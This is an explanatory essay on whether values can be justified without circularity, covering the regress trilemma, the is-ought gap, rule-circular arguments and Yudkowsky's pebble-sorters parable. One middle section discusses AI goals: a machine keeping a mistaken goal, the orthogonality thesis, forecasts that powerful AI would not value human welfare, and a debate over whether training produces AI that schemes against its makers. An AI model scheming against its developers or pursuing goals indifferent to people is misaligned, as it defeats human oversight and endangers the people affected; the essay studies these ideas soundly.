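# Can a framework of values be justified from within? Circular moral justification and the pebble-sorters

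## Why giving reasons for one's own values seems to end in a circle

Moral philosophers ask what reasons people can give for their values and what makes those reasons good. Everyday values are fairly easy to justify because most of them rest on other values, but the most basic values are harder. A person's basic values and the standards they use to judge reasons for and against values make up a *framework of values*, which a whole group can share. Anyone who defends such a framework needs a standard for telling a good defence from a bad one. The most readily available standard is part of the framework, so the defender seems to assume what is in dispute.

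Ancient sceptics raised the same difficulty about beliefs of every kind, and modern discussions of values still borrow their arguments. The gap between what is and what ought to be adds a complication specific to values.

### A chain of "why?" questions

In *The Meaning of Right*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) describes a train bearing down on a child strapped to the tracks. A bystander can justify pressing a button because it pulls a string, pulling the string because it flips a switch, and flipping the switch because it stops the train and saves the child. Each of these answers depends on the next, because if an outcome is right, then, other things being equal, a step that brings it about is right too. Someone may then ask why the child should live.

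Some people answer in the same style, saying that the child may grow up to be a trading partner or a great scientist. The questioner can then ask why anyone should want trading partners or science. Others cite a general rule, that for any child it is better to live than to die, and the questioner asks where the rule came from. Yudkowsky defends such questions against the charge of pedantry with the example of a mugger who says that you should give him your wallet because then he will have your money, and he should have your money. Someone who never asks a second "why?" cannot challenge the mugger's argument.

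If someone asks for the reason behind a value, then for the reason behind that reason, and so on, the chain of reasons can go only three ways. It stops at something with no further reason, continues forever with new reasons, or returns to an earlier reason and forms a circle. If there are several reasons at each step, the same holds along every branch. In a comment on Gordon Seidoh Worley's essay *The Problem of the Criterion* (2021), the researcher Abram Demski says that every mathematical structure has at least one circle, endless chain or unsupported starting point.

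None of these is comfortable. Nobody can run through an endless chain, and even if someone had one, Yudkowsky notes, a critic could ask why that chain and not another. A circle (this child matters because human lives matter, and human lives matter because children like this one do) seems to say the same thing twice. Most people would prefer to stop at the child's life and treat it as a *terminal value*, something valued for itself and not for what it leads to. But people who once enslaved defeated enemies also had a place to stop. Yudkowsky suspects that in the earliest times nobody even tried to argue that the slaves were better off; anyone who had tried would have seemed mad.

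### The trilemma, ancient and modern

Aristotle recognised the threat of an endless regress and answered that first principles need no proof. The best-known ancient form of the argument is in the Five Modes, a later set of argument patterns meant to make people suspend judgement. Historians credit them to a sceptic called Agrippa, about whom little else is known. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Agrippa (c. 50 BCE–c. 150 CE)*, the two ancient sources are a brief notice by Diogenes Laertius and a longer treatment by Sextus Empiricus, who does not name Agrippa. The entry also describes Agrippa as sorting sceptical arguments by form, where earlier sceptics had sorted them by subject. This makes the modes easy to apply to values.

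Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists five modes: discrepancy, regress, relativity, hypothesis and circular reasoning. Discrepancy (people disagree, and nobody has settled the matter) and relativity (how a thing appears depends on who is judging) create the need for a proof. Regress, hypothesis and circularity then block every way of supplying one. By "hypothesis" Sextus means taking something for granted without demonstration, and his attack on it bears most directly on terminal values. He says that an opponent who assumes the opposite is "no less worthy of credence", and that if assuming something could prove it, we could simply assume the conclusion. Suppose one person stops giving reasons at "children's lives matter" and another stops at "only my own family's lives matter". If stopping is all that either of them has done, neither value is better justified than the other.

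Sextus concludes that one should suspend judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that this Pyrrhonian scepticism questions whether belief is rational, while modern scepticism questions whether knowledge is possible. Demski makes a version of the familiar reply that nobody needed certainty in the first place, arguing that people who reason in probabilities can grant that nothing is certain. This reply works against a demand for certainty but is much weaker against Sextus, because someone who is only 80 per cent confident that the child should live can still be asked why their confidence is 80 per cent rather than 5.

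The modern form comes from the German philosopher Hans Albert, who named it the "Münchhausen trilemma" in 1968, after the baron of the tall tales who pulls himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Havlík (2025), in *Hans Albert, Münchhausenovo trilema a bootstrapová racionalita*, traces it partly to Albert's disputes with contemporaries such as Karl-Otto Apel, who held that anyone who argues at all has already accepted certain norms. In an essay of 1971, reprinted in a later collection, Albert (2011), in *Kritische Vernunft und rationale Praxis*, sets the trilemma out like this. If one demands a justification for everything, one must choose between

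- an infinite regress, which nobody can carry out;
- a logical circle, which justifies nothing;
- breaking off at some point, which is feasible but arbitrary, because it suspends the demand.

Philosophers have mostly stopped the chain of reasons at some point, and Albert has little patience with the names they give that point, such as self-evidence or ultimate justification. He calls every such stopping point a dogma, and argues that it makes no difference whether it is a statement, an intuition or an experience, or whether it was reached by deduction or induction. He also observes that people can turn any belief into a dogma, since no belief is immune to criticism by nature and people make it immune by a decision they could have made differently. For values this is the most troubling part of the argument, because it means that treating a value as basic does not count in its favour.

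The trilemma's division into three outcomes is a matter of logic, but the claim that all three are worthless is contestable. Demski thinks people find it plausible that every belief needs a justification, that circular justifications do not count, and that endless chains do not count. These ideas cannot all be true, so at least one has to go. He treats the regress as a warning to beginners against naive ideas of justification, which seems fair, though it leaves open which idea to drop.

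### The problem of the criterion

Albert himself replaced the demand for justification with critical testing, which means holding every view open to objection, comparing it with rivals, and keeping what survives. Wigand Siebel, in a review of Albert's *Traktat über kritische Vernunft*, reports that Albert extended this to ethics, where ultimate values would become hypotheses that people may revise. Siebel objects that a test needs a standard, and that the tester must have it before the test begins. If Albert names a standard, such as explanatory power, a critic can ask what justifies it, and the trilemma returns. If he declines to name one, his choices are mere decisions. The objection is strong in the moral case, because a person who wants to test compassion against its rivals has to know what would count as compassion failing.

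Siebel has run into what philosophers call the *problem of the criterion*. In its general form, we seem to need a method for telling knowledge from error before we can say which beliefs are knowledge, but we also seem to need some clear cases of knowledge to choose the method. Likewise, we need a standard to pick out good values, but we need some idea of which values are good to pick the standard. Suppose somebody proposes that a value is good if it makes the people who hold it happy. A critic describes a community of contented torturers, and the proposal looks hopeless. But the critic has relied on the judgment that torture is bad, which is one of the judgments the standard was meant to test.

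The problem is closely related to the regress. *Agrippan Problems* (2020), a paper in the journal *Logos and Episteme*, derives both from the modes in Sextus, who already described people settling disputes about the senses by appeal to thought and disputes about thought by appeal to the senses. Demski reasonably complains that the label now covers several different questions, among them how to answer a sceptic, where knowledge comes from and what one ought to believe, and that people who have solved one think they have solved the rest. The narrower problem that matters for values is that standards and particular judgments each seem to depend on the other for justification.

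The doubter faces this problem too. When he was younger, Yudkowsky thought he knew nothing about morality. He later wished he could ask his former self why, if he knew nothing, he rejected the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says" (Ming is the villain of the *Flash Gordon* comics). Rejecting the rule means claiming to know something about what morality is not. Even the principle that moral claims need justifying is a norm, and a person who knew nothing about morality would have no reason to trust it. This suggests that nobody can judge a framework of values without already relying on some standard, though it doesn't justify any particular value.

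### From "is" to "ought"

People who disagree about a fact can hope to settle it by observation. If they disagree about a length, for example, they can check their ruler against a second one. Observation helps less with disagreements about values, for a reason people usually trace to the Scottish philosopher David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume remarked that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without ever explaining the step. He is usually read as saying that no set of purely factual premises entails a conclusion about what anyone ought to do.

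In the railway case, the train will kill the child, the switch will stop the train, and the child wants to live. These facts don't imply that anyone should flip the switch unless we add a premise such as "people ought to prevent a death when they easily can", which is a value drawn from somebody's framework. So the moral regress is harder to end than the factual one. Albert would say that even an observation is open to doubt, but in the moral case an observation that nobody doubted would still not be enough, because two people could agree on every fact about the train and disagree about whether to flip the switch.

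The gap between facts and values limits what can be deduced, but it does not make facts irrelevant. Albert sharply separated factual statements from value judgments, but he also proposed "bridge principles" between them, which Siebel describes. One is that *ought* implies *can*, so if nobody can stop a train by shouting at it, nobody has a duty to. Another, the "congruence postulate", rules out norms that presuppose things that have no place in human knowledge, so a duty to appease a river spirit would lapse along with the belief in the spirit. People can use principles like these to reject values on factual grounds. It is much harder to see how they could use them to establish a value, and "ought implies can" already contains an "ought", so it is not a purely factual principle.

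Siebel is also unconvinced, but he goes further and denies that the gap exists. He argues that measuring something, whether its weight or its intelligence, already evaluates it. He seems to use "evaluate" in two senses, since a person can put ten stones in order of weight without learning whether to prefer the heavy ones.

### Explaining, persuading, justifying

The question "Why do you think the child should live?" is ambiguous. The person asking may want an *explanation* of how the speaker came to hold the value, in which case upbringing or natural selection might be a good answer. They may want *persuasion*, an answer that would convince a doubter. Or they may want a *justification*, a reason that actually supports the value. Demski finds a similar ambiguity in "How do you know?", which can be a request for how a belief arose or for what supports it. Yudkowsky separates the question of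 how human brains come to label things "right", which he treats as plain cognitive science, from the question of what is right, although he expects an answer to the first to help with the second.

Explaining why someone holds a value, or persuading someone to accept it, is different from justifying it. A man's childhood may fully explain his contempt for foreigners without giving it any support. Charm or fear can persuade people of almost anything, and a good argument can fail to persuade them. Yudkowsky imagines someone who agrees that it is better to save the child but cannot see why that makes it better to press the button. Perhaps nothing would persuade this person, but hardly anyone would conclude that pressing the button is unjustified. Albert draws a related distinction when he calls dogmas epistemologically worthless but not necessarily psychologically worthless, since they meet a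 deep human need for certainty.

Many quick arguments about morality depend on confusing justification with persuasion or explanation. One example is "You could never convince a psychopath, so your values have no justification," which moves from a failure to persuade to a lack of justification. Another is "You only care about children because evolution made you," which reaches the same conclusion from an explanation. Either step might be defensible, but only with a further premise that people seldom supply. People also make the reverse mistake of treating an explanation as a justification. One commenter on Worley's essay denies that there was ever a troubling circle, because nobody starts with an empty mind and people pick up and refine their notion of truth as they grow up. This is a plausible account of where standards come from, but it doesn't show whether they are any good.

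### Internal and external justification

*Internal justification* supports a framework using only premises and standards that belong to it. It can still alter how someone lives. For example, a woman who values both kindness and consistency might notice that she ignores the suffering of strangers, decide that this fits badly with the rest of her values, and change. *External justification* supports a framework in a way that does not depend on already accepting it. People generally want this kind when they ask whether their values are *really* right, and it is the kind that the trilemma threatens most.

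Whether a justification is internal or external to a framework doesn't depend on whether it persuades people. An argument may persuade a whole audience because everyone in it already shares the framework, but its support is still internal. An external justification, if there were one, might persuade nobody.

Theories of justification differ over which branch of the trilemma they defend. Foundationalists hold that some beliefs or values are justified without support from other beliefs or values, and that everything else rests on these. Coherentists hold that beliefs and values support one another, and that each is justified by how well it fits with the rest. They generally picture this support as a web rather than a single loop. A few philosophers, the infinitists, defend the endless chain.

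People have proposed several responses to the circularity of justifying values. One is to accept some circles, because an argument that uses a rule to support that same rule may be less empty than one that lists its conclusion among its premises. A framework may also be able to fail by its own standards, in which case meeting them would give it some support. Yudkowsky fixes the meaning of "right" so that the word refers to our own standard. Other philosophers look for arguments that bind every rational agent, for moral facts that hold independently of what anyone values, or for a foundation in evolution and natural function. Others rely on reflection, either adjusting principles and particular judgments until they fit together or asking what a person would value after thinking it through. Another of Yudkowsky's 2008 stories describes the pebble-sorters, a species whose ruling passion is building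 heaps of pebbles of the correct size. Each proposal can be tested by asking whether the pebble-sorters could use the same argument to defend their heaps.

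## The pebble-sorters story and what it argues

Yudkowsky published the pebble-sorters' story, *Sorting Pebbles into Correct Heaps*, in August 2008. The pebble-sorters build correct heaps and scatter incorrect ones. Their philosophers all hold that sorting is the meaning of life and that nothing else can justify eating, mating or going to work. Yudkowsky doesn't settle how they came to care so much, but mentions runaway sexual selection as one possible cause. The pebble-sorters can usually recognise a small correct heap, but they cannot say what makes it correct.

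### The arithmetic behind the heaps

In early times the pebble-sorters built heaps of 23 or 29 and did not know what to think of larger ones. Three thousand years before the story's present, a leader called Biko built a heap of 91 and declared it correct, and his followers copied it. Over the following centuries educated pebble-sorters came to feel that 91 was wrong, and they eventually scattered every such heap, including Biko's original, made of 91 different gemstones. Much later, two countries fought a nuclear war over heaps of 1957. A philosopher ended it by showing a heap of 103 next to a heap of 19, and even the side that favoured 1957 reluctantly agreed to stop building such heaps for the time being.

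Yudkowsky never explains why this display was so persuasive. The correct heaps are those with a prime number of pebbles, meaning a whole number greater than 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself. If the number is composite, meaning the product of two smaller whole numbers, you can lay the pebbles out as a full rectangle with at least two rows. Biko's 91 pebbles make 7 rows of 13. The disputed 1957 make 19 rows of 103, so the two heaps on display gave the height and width of the rectangle.

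The mistakes are understandable. Both 91 and 1957 are odd, neither ends in 5, and 3 divides neither of them, so they pass the checks most people would try first. The next prime, 7, divides 91, but a checker has to try 7, 11, 13 and 17 on 1957 before reaching a divisor, 19. Finding a divisor tends to take longer as heaps grow, but confirming one takes a single multiplication. This explains why the pebble-sorters agree about small heaps and fight about large ones, and how displaying a divisor could end a war.

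### What the two parties get wrong

After the war, some philosophers called Heap Relativists conclude that no heap is really incorrect. They point out that pebble-sorters still disagree about large heaps, and suggest that opinion has drifted at random and each age sees progress only because it condemns any past that differs from it. When an opponent objects to a heap of 91 by crying "13!", they answer that finding this persuasive is just another convention.

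The disagreement doesn't support their conclusion. Pebble-sorters disagreed about 1957 because its divisors were hard to find, but it had those divisors all along. The theory of random drift also fits the evidence badly. The heaps that pebble-sorters now condemn, such as 8, 9 and 91, are all composite, and the ones they favour, such as 7, 13 and 101, are all prime. Random drift would be unlikely to produce this pattern. "13!" is a good objection to 91 because 13 divides 91, even if the person shouting it doesn't know what a divisor is.

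The Relativists would have a better case if they asked why prime heaps matter at all, since arithmetic can't answer that. But their only evidence is disagreement about which heaps are correct, which arithmetic can settle. Every pebble-sorter agrees that correct heaps matter.

The majority reject relativism and believe in progress. Richer and better educated civilisations have come to agree about heaps that their ancestors disputed. More intelligent species also build more correct heaps. The pebble-sorters' nearest relatives, the Pebpanzees, build heaps of 2 or 3 and occasionally an incorrect 9, while fish build none. The pebble-sorters are about to create self-improving artificial intelligence, and the majority infer that a superintelligence would immediately see which heaps are correct. The Relativists warn that such a machine might settle on heaps of 8, but the majority reply that a mind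 stupid enough to do that would be no threat.

The majority's evidence of improvement comes from minds that already wanted to build correct heaps. Among such minds, more intelligence means fewer mistakes, but this doesn't show that intelligence would create the desire in a mind that lacked it. The example of fish doesn't show that intelligence produces the desire either, because fish lack both.

The majority also imagine that Biko had built a machine whose only goal was to make as many heaps of 91 as possible. They are sure that it would eventually notice its error and change its goal to favour 101 or 103. But the machine would judge that change, like any other action, by how many heaps of 91 would result, and switching would result in fewer. It could know that 91 is 7 × 13 and still keep its goal. If Biko had instead managed to give it the goal of building *correct* heaps, greater intelligence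 would have exposed his mistake about 91. Intelligence helps a mind find errors in how it pursues a goal, but the mind can find an error in the goal itself only if it has some further standard to judge the goal by.

*Superintelligence 9*, an online discussion of intelligence and goals, includes an argument that would repair the majority's inference. If there are moral facts, more intelligent minds discover more of them, and discovering them motivates a mind to act, then a sufficiently intelligent mind would behave morally. The last condition fails for heaps, because a reader who has followed the arithmetic knows the standard better than the pebble-sorters do and still feels no urge to scatter any. Moral facts might differ from facts about primes in this respect, but that would need a separate argument.

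Both parties confuse three questions. The first is whether a heap is correct by the pebble-sorters' standard, and heaps of 8 or 91 are not, whatever anybody thinks. The second is whether a different kind of mind could discover that standard, which it could if it knew some arithmetic and saw enough heaps. The third is whether it would then care about the standard, and that depends on the mind. The Relativists see that a machine might not care, but wrongly infer that heaps of 8 would be no worse than heaps of 7. The majority see that 8 is incorrect and that a clever machine could tell, but wrongly infer that the machine would care. The Relativists are therefore right to warn about the machine, although their reason is mistaken.

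### The challenge to human values

It is still unclear whether the pebble-sorters are right to care about prime heaps at all. They could say that the importance of heaps is obvious, that all their civilisations have accepted it, and that they have thought hard about it and corrected serious errors, such as Biko's. People defend compassion in much the same way, saying that suffering is obviously bad, that nearly everyone agrees, and that humanity has corrected serious errors, such as slavery. What can we say for our values that the pebble-sorters could not say for theirs?

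We can test any defence of a framework of values by replacing our values with the pebble-sorters' throughout the argument and checking whether the premises have as much support as before. The substituted version is a *parallel argument*. If it is as good as the original, the original cannot show that our values are right and theirs are not. The original may still be a decent internal justification, and the existence of a parallel does not show that anyone's values are mistaken.

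To break the parallel, a defender needs a premise that holds for us but not for the pebble-sorters. True differences are easy to find; for example, a child can suffer and a heap of pebbles cannot. But a difference only helps if it matters, and the pebble-sorters don't think this one does, because suffering has no bearing on whether a heap's size is prime. They could reply that sorting produces correct heaps and rescuing children generally doesn't. Each side would be using its own framework to decide which differences matter.

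One can reasonably object that the demand for external justification is unfair, because it forbids us to use moral judgments to assess a moral claim, and nobody would forbid a physicist to use physics. But if we relax the demand for ourselves, we must relax it for the pebble-sorters too, and then both sides can justify their values. Yudkowsky responds by denying that the two sides disagree. He argues that our word "right" refers to our standard and their word "correct" refers to theirs.

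### How far the analogy holds

The pebble-sorters have a single exact criterion, and a calculation will show whether a heap meets it. Humans value kindness, fairness, freedom, loyalty and much else. These values are mostly vague and often conflict, and no calculation will show whether it is wrong to lie to spare a friend's feelings.

This difference weakens part of what the story suggests about us. Readers can see that the Relativists are mistaken because they can see the hidden rule. Nobody has found a comparable rule behind human moral judgments, or shown that everyone's judgments follow the same one. If two people agree on all the facts about euthanasia and still disagree about whether to allow it, there may be nothing like the heaps of 19 and 103 to settle the question. Disagreement is therefore better evidence for relativism about human morality than about heaps. It is not conclusive,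 because a vague standard can still have clear cases, just as people argue about who counts as bald but agree that a man with no hair does.

The difference does much less to answer the challenge. Pebble-sorters with messier tastes might weigh the number of pebbles against their colour, their age and the symmetry of the heap, and never stop arguing about the balance. They would be more like us, but we would not think their heaps any more worth building. Having several values is useful because people can criticise one value from the standpoint of the others, as when a man's pity for a gang's victims makes him question his loyalty to the gang. But the messier pebble-sorters could do this too, even though those who judge everything by prime numbers cannot.

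### Would rational pebble-sorters see heap-sorting as pointless?

Some readers reply that truly rational pebble-sorters would come to see their passion as pointless. A man may spend years collecting stamps and then wonder why he bothered, but he wonders because he also wants other things, perhaps company or adventure, that the stamps haven't brought him. The pebble-sorters have no other basic value to set against heap-sorting, and by their standard an activity is pointless if it doesn't lead to correct heaps.

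The reply might rest instead on the general principle that a rational agent drops any value for which it can give no further reason. But that principle is too strong. As the regress of "why?" questions showed, people also run out of reasons when they defend saving a child from a train, so the principle would require them to stop caring about the child.

Yudkowsky gave a more general answer in his contribution to Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), using the example of a machine that pursues paperclips. Suppose some mind is appalled by the folly of this. Its reaction depends on how it ranks the options, and Yudkowsky says he can "exhibit a slightly different mind that computes < instead of >" at that point. The altered mind ranks paperclips above whatever the appalled mind preferred, and it can plan just as well.

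Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Nate Soares describe how such a mind could work in *Orthogonality*, on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family. This person would work out how to make a great many cubes and would keep going even though cubes are boring. If the same calculations directly drove the actions of another mind, one with no family or further purpose, it would make cubes just as skilfully, and boredom would still give it no reason to stop. They add that if we call its goal arbitrary, it can say the same of ours. They call their general claim the *orthogonality thesis*: a mind's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently.

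This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that skill at planning is enough to make values converge. It is weaker against a philosopher who thinks that being rational also means responding to good reasons, and that titanium cubes provide none. Such a philosopher can accept that the cube-maker is possible but still call it irrational, though they would need to argue that every rational agent must value certain things. Yudkowsky and Soares also grant that it can make sense to tell another human being that they value the wrong things, because people have preferences about their own preferences and an argument can appeal to those. The story gives the pebble-sorters no such preferences, but if they had them, some might be persuaded to stop sorting.

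### The Correct-Nest parable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares retell the story with aliens who feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones. *Orthogonality* continues a conversation between two of these aliens, a boy-bird and a girl-bird. The boy worries that their nests might be arbitrary. The girl replies that 13 really is correct and 9 really is not, but that their own nature leads them to ask which numbers are correct. She compares this to humour. If aliens never laughed, jokes could still be funny, and the aliens would not be mistaken about them, because they would not be judging whether things are funny.

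The boy is not satisfied, so she separates two meanings of "arbitrary". His love of vanilla bird seed is arbitrary in the sense that no argument would make every possible mind share it, but not in the sense of being up to him, since he cannot make himself prefer chocolate by willpower. Nobody in the 2008 story holds her position, which rejects both the Relativists' claim that no heap is incorrect and the majority's faith that clever minds will come to care. A human could say exactly the same about kindness, so her defence gives no reason to favour either nests or kindness over the other.

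The book uses the parable to support a forecast about AI. Most alien species would not want a prime number of stones in their homes, because there are so many other things to want. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that, in the same way, most powerful AI systems built by anything like current methods would not choose a future full of happy, free people. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, also on the book's website, they describe caring about people in the right way as a narrow target. A machine with some preference for "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until somebody wished for the end of humanity, or might count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes. They argue that developers who rush to build superintelligence will probably miss the target, not that it is impossible to hit.

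Critics object that counting possible preferences does not show which ones are likely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) made this objection before the book came out, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They were responding to a related argument that training will probably produce AI systems that scheme against their makers, because so many different goals would lead a system to scheme. They apply the same reasoning to a case where the result is known. Researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million addition problems that two four-digit numbers can form. Such networks do well on problems they have not seen, even though almost all the possible functions that fit those 992 answers get most of the other sums wrong. Someone who only counted functions would expect the network to fail on new problems, but it succeeds because training strongly favours some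 functions over others.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that one should give every possibility the same probability when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one divides up the possibilities. The online essay *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which concerns a random chord (a straight line joining two points on a circle) and an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the same circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks its two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles, and 1/4 if one picks its midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no single answer unless one specifies how the chord is generated. In the discussion below the essay, its author accepts that counting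 gives some evidence but adds a biological counterexample. Only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA for a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs, yet evolution has produced legs many times.

In *If AIs are trained on human data, doesn't that make them likelier...*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that training on human data makes human-like preferences more likely, but say that it doesn't help much. They compare it to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* instead of the complete works of Shakespeare, which is enormously more likely to succeed but still hopeless. The comparison only works if training has almost as little direction as the monkeys' typing, which critics deny. The forecast therefore depends less on counting than on another argument in the book, that training gives a system a complicated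 mix of drives which will have unintended results once the system is more intelligent and its circumstances change.

The orthogonality thesis does not show that such values are likely either. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that it does not show how easy or hard it is to give an AI a particular goal, and *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* warns against treating a combination of intelligence and goals as likely because it is possible. But the challenge to human values requires only the possibility. Even if almost every intelligent species were kind, the kind species would still have to explain why their values are better than those of the rare species that sorts pebbles.

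## When circular support counts as evidence and when it does not

If every defence of a framework of values relies on that framework, it matters whether a circular argument can ever support anything. Philosophers have studied this question most closely for *induction*, which is reasoning from what people have observed to what they have not. For example, people expect the sun to rise tomorrow because it has always risen before. The natural answer to why the past is any guide to the future is that relying on it has worked so far, but that answer also treats the past as a guide to the future. Hume raised this difficulty too, and philosophers still disagree about how to meet it.

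### Using a rule to support the same rule

An argument is *premise-circular* if its conclusion is among its premises, and *rule-circular* if it uses a rule of reasoning to support that same rule. "Heaps of 7 are correct, because heaps of 7 are correct" is premise-circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains that defending induction by its past success is rule-circular. Let R be the rule "if most observed Fs have been Gs, infer that most Fs are Gs". A defender of R observes that most inferences made with R have succeeded, and infers that most inferences made with R succeed, including those nobody has checked yet. The premise covers only past inferences, so it does not contain the conclusion, but the defender needs R to infer the conclusion from it.

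Some philosophers, including James Van Cleve and David Papineau, hold that premise-circularity ruins an argument but rule-circularity does not. One reason is that people may not need to know that a rule is reliable before they use it. A child, for example, learns that stoves burn without having any view about induction. On this account, called externalism, someone who reasons from justified premises by a rule that is in fact reliable reaches a justified conclusion, even if that conclusion is that the rule is reliable.

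Marc Lange describes another defence, that a fundamental rule has nothing more basic to rest on, so the most anyone can ask is that it supports itself. Even deduction seems to be in this position. In Lewis Carroll's 1895 dialogue, a Tortoise accepts *p* and accepts "if *p*, then *q*", but won't infer *q*. Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if both of those are true then *q* is true, but the Tortoise still won't infer *q*, and no number of extra premises helps. Nobody can argue a person into using a rule if every argument requires the person to use it already.

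These defences explain why rule-circularity may be unavoidable, but they don't show that it does any good. In *Tracking Track Records* (2000), the philosopher Peter Lipton remarks that the distinction between premises and rules is not enough by itself, because we still need to explain why circularity should be less harmful in a rule than in a premise.

### Counter-induction and the urn

Suppose some people reason by *counter-induction*. When most observed As have been Bs, they infer that it is not the case that most As are Bs. Most counter-inductive arguments have failed, so by their rule it is not the case that most counter-inductive arguments fail. This argument, which the philosopher Wesley Salmon discussed in 1963, has the same structure as the inductive defence of induction. If supporting itself were enough to justify a rule, both rules would be justified.

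Yudkowsky describes similar creatures in *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, a July 2008 essay. They think that the more often something happens, the less likely it is to happen again. When someone asks why they stick to a method that never works, they reply, "Because it's never worked for us before!"

Two people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence without either making a mistake in calculation. Yudkowsky considers an urn from which someone has drawn 9 balls, 3 red and 6 white. The chance a person should give to the next ball being red depends on what they believed about the urn beforehand, which statisticians call a *prior*. One person may think that each draw has the same fixed chance of being red, and that before any draws every value of this chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Laplace's rule of succession then gives (3 + 1)/(9 + 2), or 4/11. Another may think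 that the urn started with 10 red and 10 white balls and that nobody puts balls back. In that case 7 red and 4 white remain, so the chance is 7/11. Both began by giving red a chance of 1/2, so the draws made the first person expect red less and the second expect it more.

Papineau accepts that the counter-inductive argument exists and that the inductive one will not convert a counter-inductor or a sceptic. He thinks it was never meant to, and that its value is in checking that people's existing beliefs fit together. Unlike induction, counter-induction supports itself only while it is failing. If it began to succeed, its users would have to infer that it would stop succeeding, whereas people who use induction successfully have grounds to continue. But this difference would not persuade counter-inductors, because they treat a rule's past failures as a reason to keep using it.

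A different approach avoids self-support. *In Search for Optimal Methods* describes the philosopher Gerhard Schurz's *meta-induction*, which applies induction to methods of prediction. In its simplest version, a person looks at the records of all the available methods and copies whichever has predicted best so far. Schurz aims to show that some strategy of this kind is the best available choice, even if one of the candidates is a clairvoyant. The approach needs results against which to score the candidates, and predictions can be scored against what actually happens.

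### Methods that recommend themselves

A method can support itself and still be bad, but failing to support itself is a more serious problem. The American philosopher David Lewis made both points in *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), using the example of consumer magazines that rate one another alongside other products. A reader who used the ratings to choose a magazine would already need to know which magazine to trust. But if a magazine rated a competitor above itself, nobody could go on trusting it completely, because following its advice would mean switching to the competitor.

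Lewis calls a method *immodest* if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He argues that immodesty is necessary for stable trust but plainly not sufficient. For example, a fortune-teller might ask her crystal ball whether crystal-gazing is reliable and see the answer "Yes".

He then asked how many methods pass. He took a family of methods due to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, each of which starts with the observed sample and adds λ imaginary objects, spread evenly over the possible kinds. If there are *k* kinds and a sample of *s* objects contains *s*ᵢ of kind *i*, the chance that a new object belongs to kind *i* is

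(*s*ᵢ + λ/*k*) / (*s* + λ).

A higher λ gives the sample less weight. With the 3 red and 6 white balls, λ = 0 gives 3/9 for red, λ = 2 gives Laplace's 4/11, and λ = 20 gives 13/29, which is still fairly close to a half.

Lewis proved that exactly one method in the family is immodest on any given sample, using Carnap's measure of accuracy, which is based on the average squared error of a method's estimates. This does not solve the problem of choosing a method, because the immodest method is λ = 0 when the sample is empty or contains only one kind of object. Someone using that method whose only observation is one red ball must be certain that the next ball is red, and someone with no evidence must be certain that any two balls have the same colour.

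Lewis kept immodesty as a requirement and suggested changing the measure of accuracy or looking at a wider family of methods. Stephen Spielman proposed that an estimate of accuracy should ignore situations that the evidence has ruled out. Lewis (1974) reports in *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty* that Spielman proved that, after this change, every method in the family recommends itself on any evidence. So the requirement selects one method, sometimes an absurd one, under one way of scoring accuracy, but excludes none under another. Anyone who hopes to justify a framework of values by showing that it approves of itself should expect the same problem, since a framework that supplies its own scoring method may score well very easily.

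### Harmless and harmful circles

Induction is an unusual case because the circle runs through the rule of inference. A circle can also run through the way a person comes to know the premises. In *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), William Alston considers someone who sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. Alston can check this belief by looking for himself, but then he also relies on sight. A camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. If he checks a large sample of such beliefs and finds 97 per cent of them true, he can infer that sense perception is reliable. That conclusion isn't among his premises, but he has used perception to establish every premise. An argument is *epistemically circular* if it supports the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that source.

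Alston argues that this kind of circularity does not stop an argument from justifying its conclusion. Suppose seeing a goldfinch justifies believing one is there, unless there is strong reason to think otherwise, and the observer needs no prior argument that sight is reliable. Then the premises are justified, and induction from them justifies the conclusion. The argument won't persuade anyone who really doubts perception, because they will doubt the premises too. It can help someone who relies on perception in practice but has never seen a reason to do so.

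Alston was not entirely satisfied with this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* quotes his 1993 complaint that it is "to offer a stone instead of bread". If crystal-gazing is reliable, a crystal-gazer can use its record to show that it is reliable, so the argument cannot separate trustworthy sources from the rest. *Selected Papers in Honor of William P. Alston* (2016) describes his overall position as surprisingly divided. He still thought that circular arguments can justify, but he also thought there is some desirable standing they cannot give to our trust in our basic sources.

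In 2004, Michael Bergmann distinguished harmless from harmful circular support by whether the person already doubts the source of the belief. Someone who starts to doubt their colour vision loses the justification for their beliefs about colours. They cannot regain it by looking at more coloured things, because the same doubt applies to each new belief. If the doubt never arose, the circularity may be harmless.

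For values, much then depends on how the pebble-sorters' story affects a reader. A reader who merely notices that someone could question compassion may still be entitled to rely on it. But the story may make another reader seriously doubt whether human moral judgment is reliable at all, and on Bergmann's account this reader cannot remove the doubt with more moral judgments. People usually ask for a justification of their deepest values because they have such a doubt, so the harmless kind of circular support is usually unavailable to them.

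### Yudkowsky's loop

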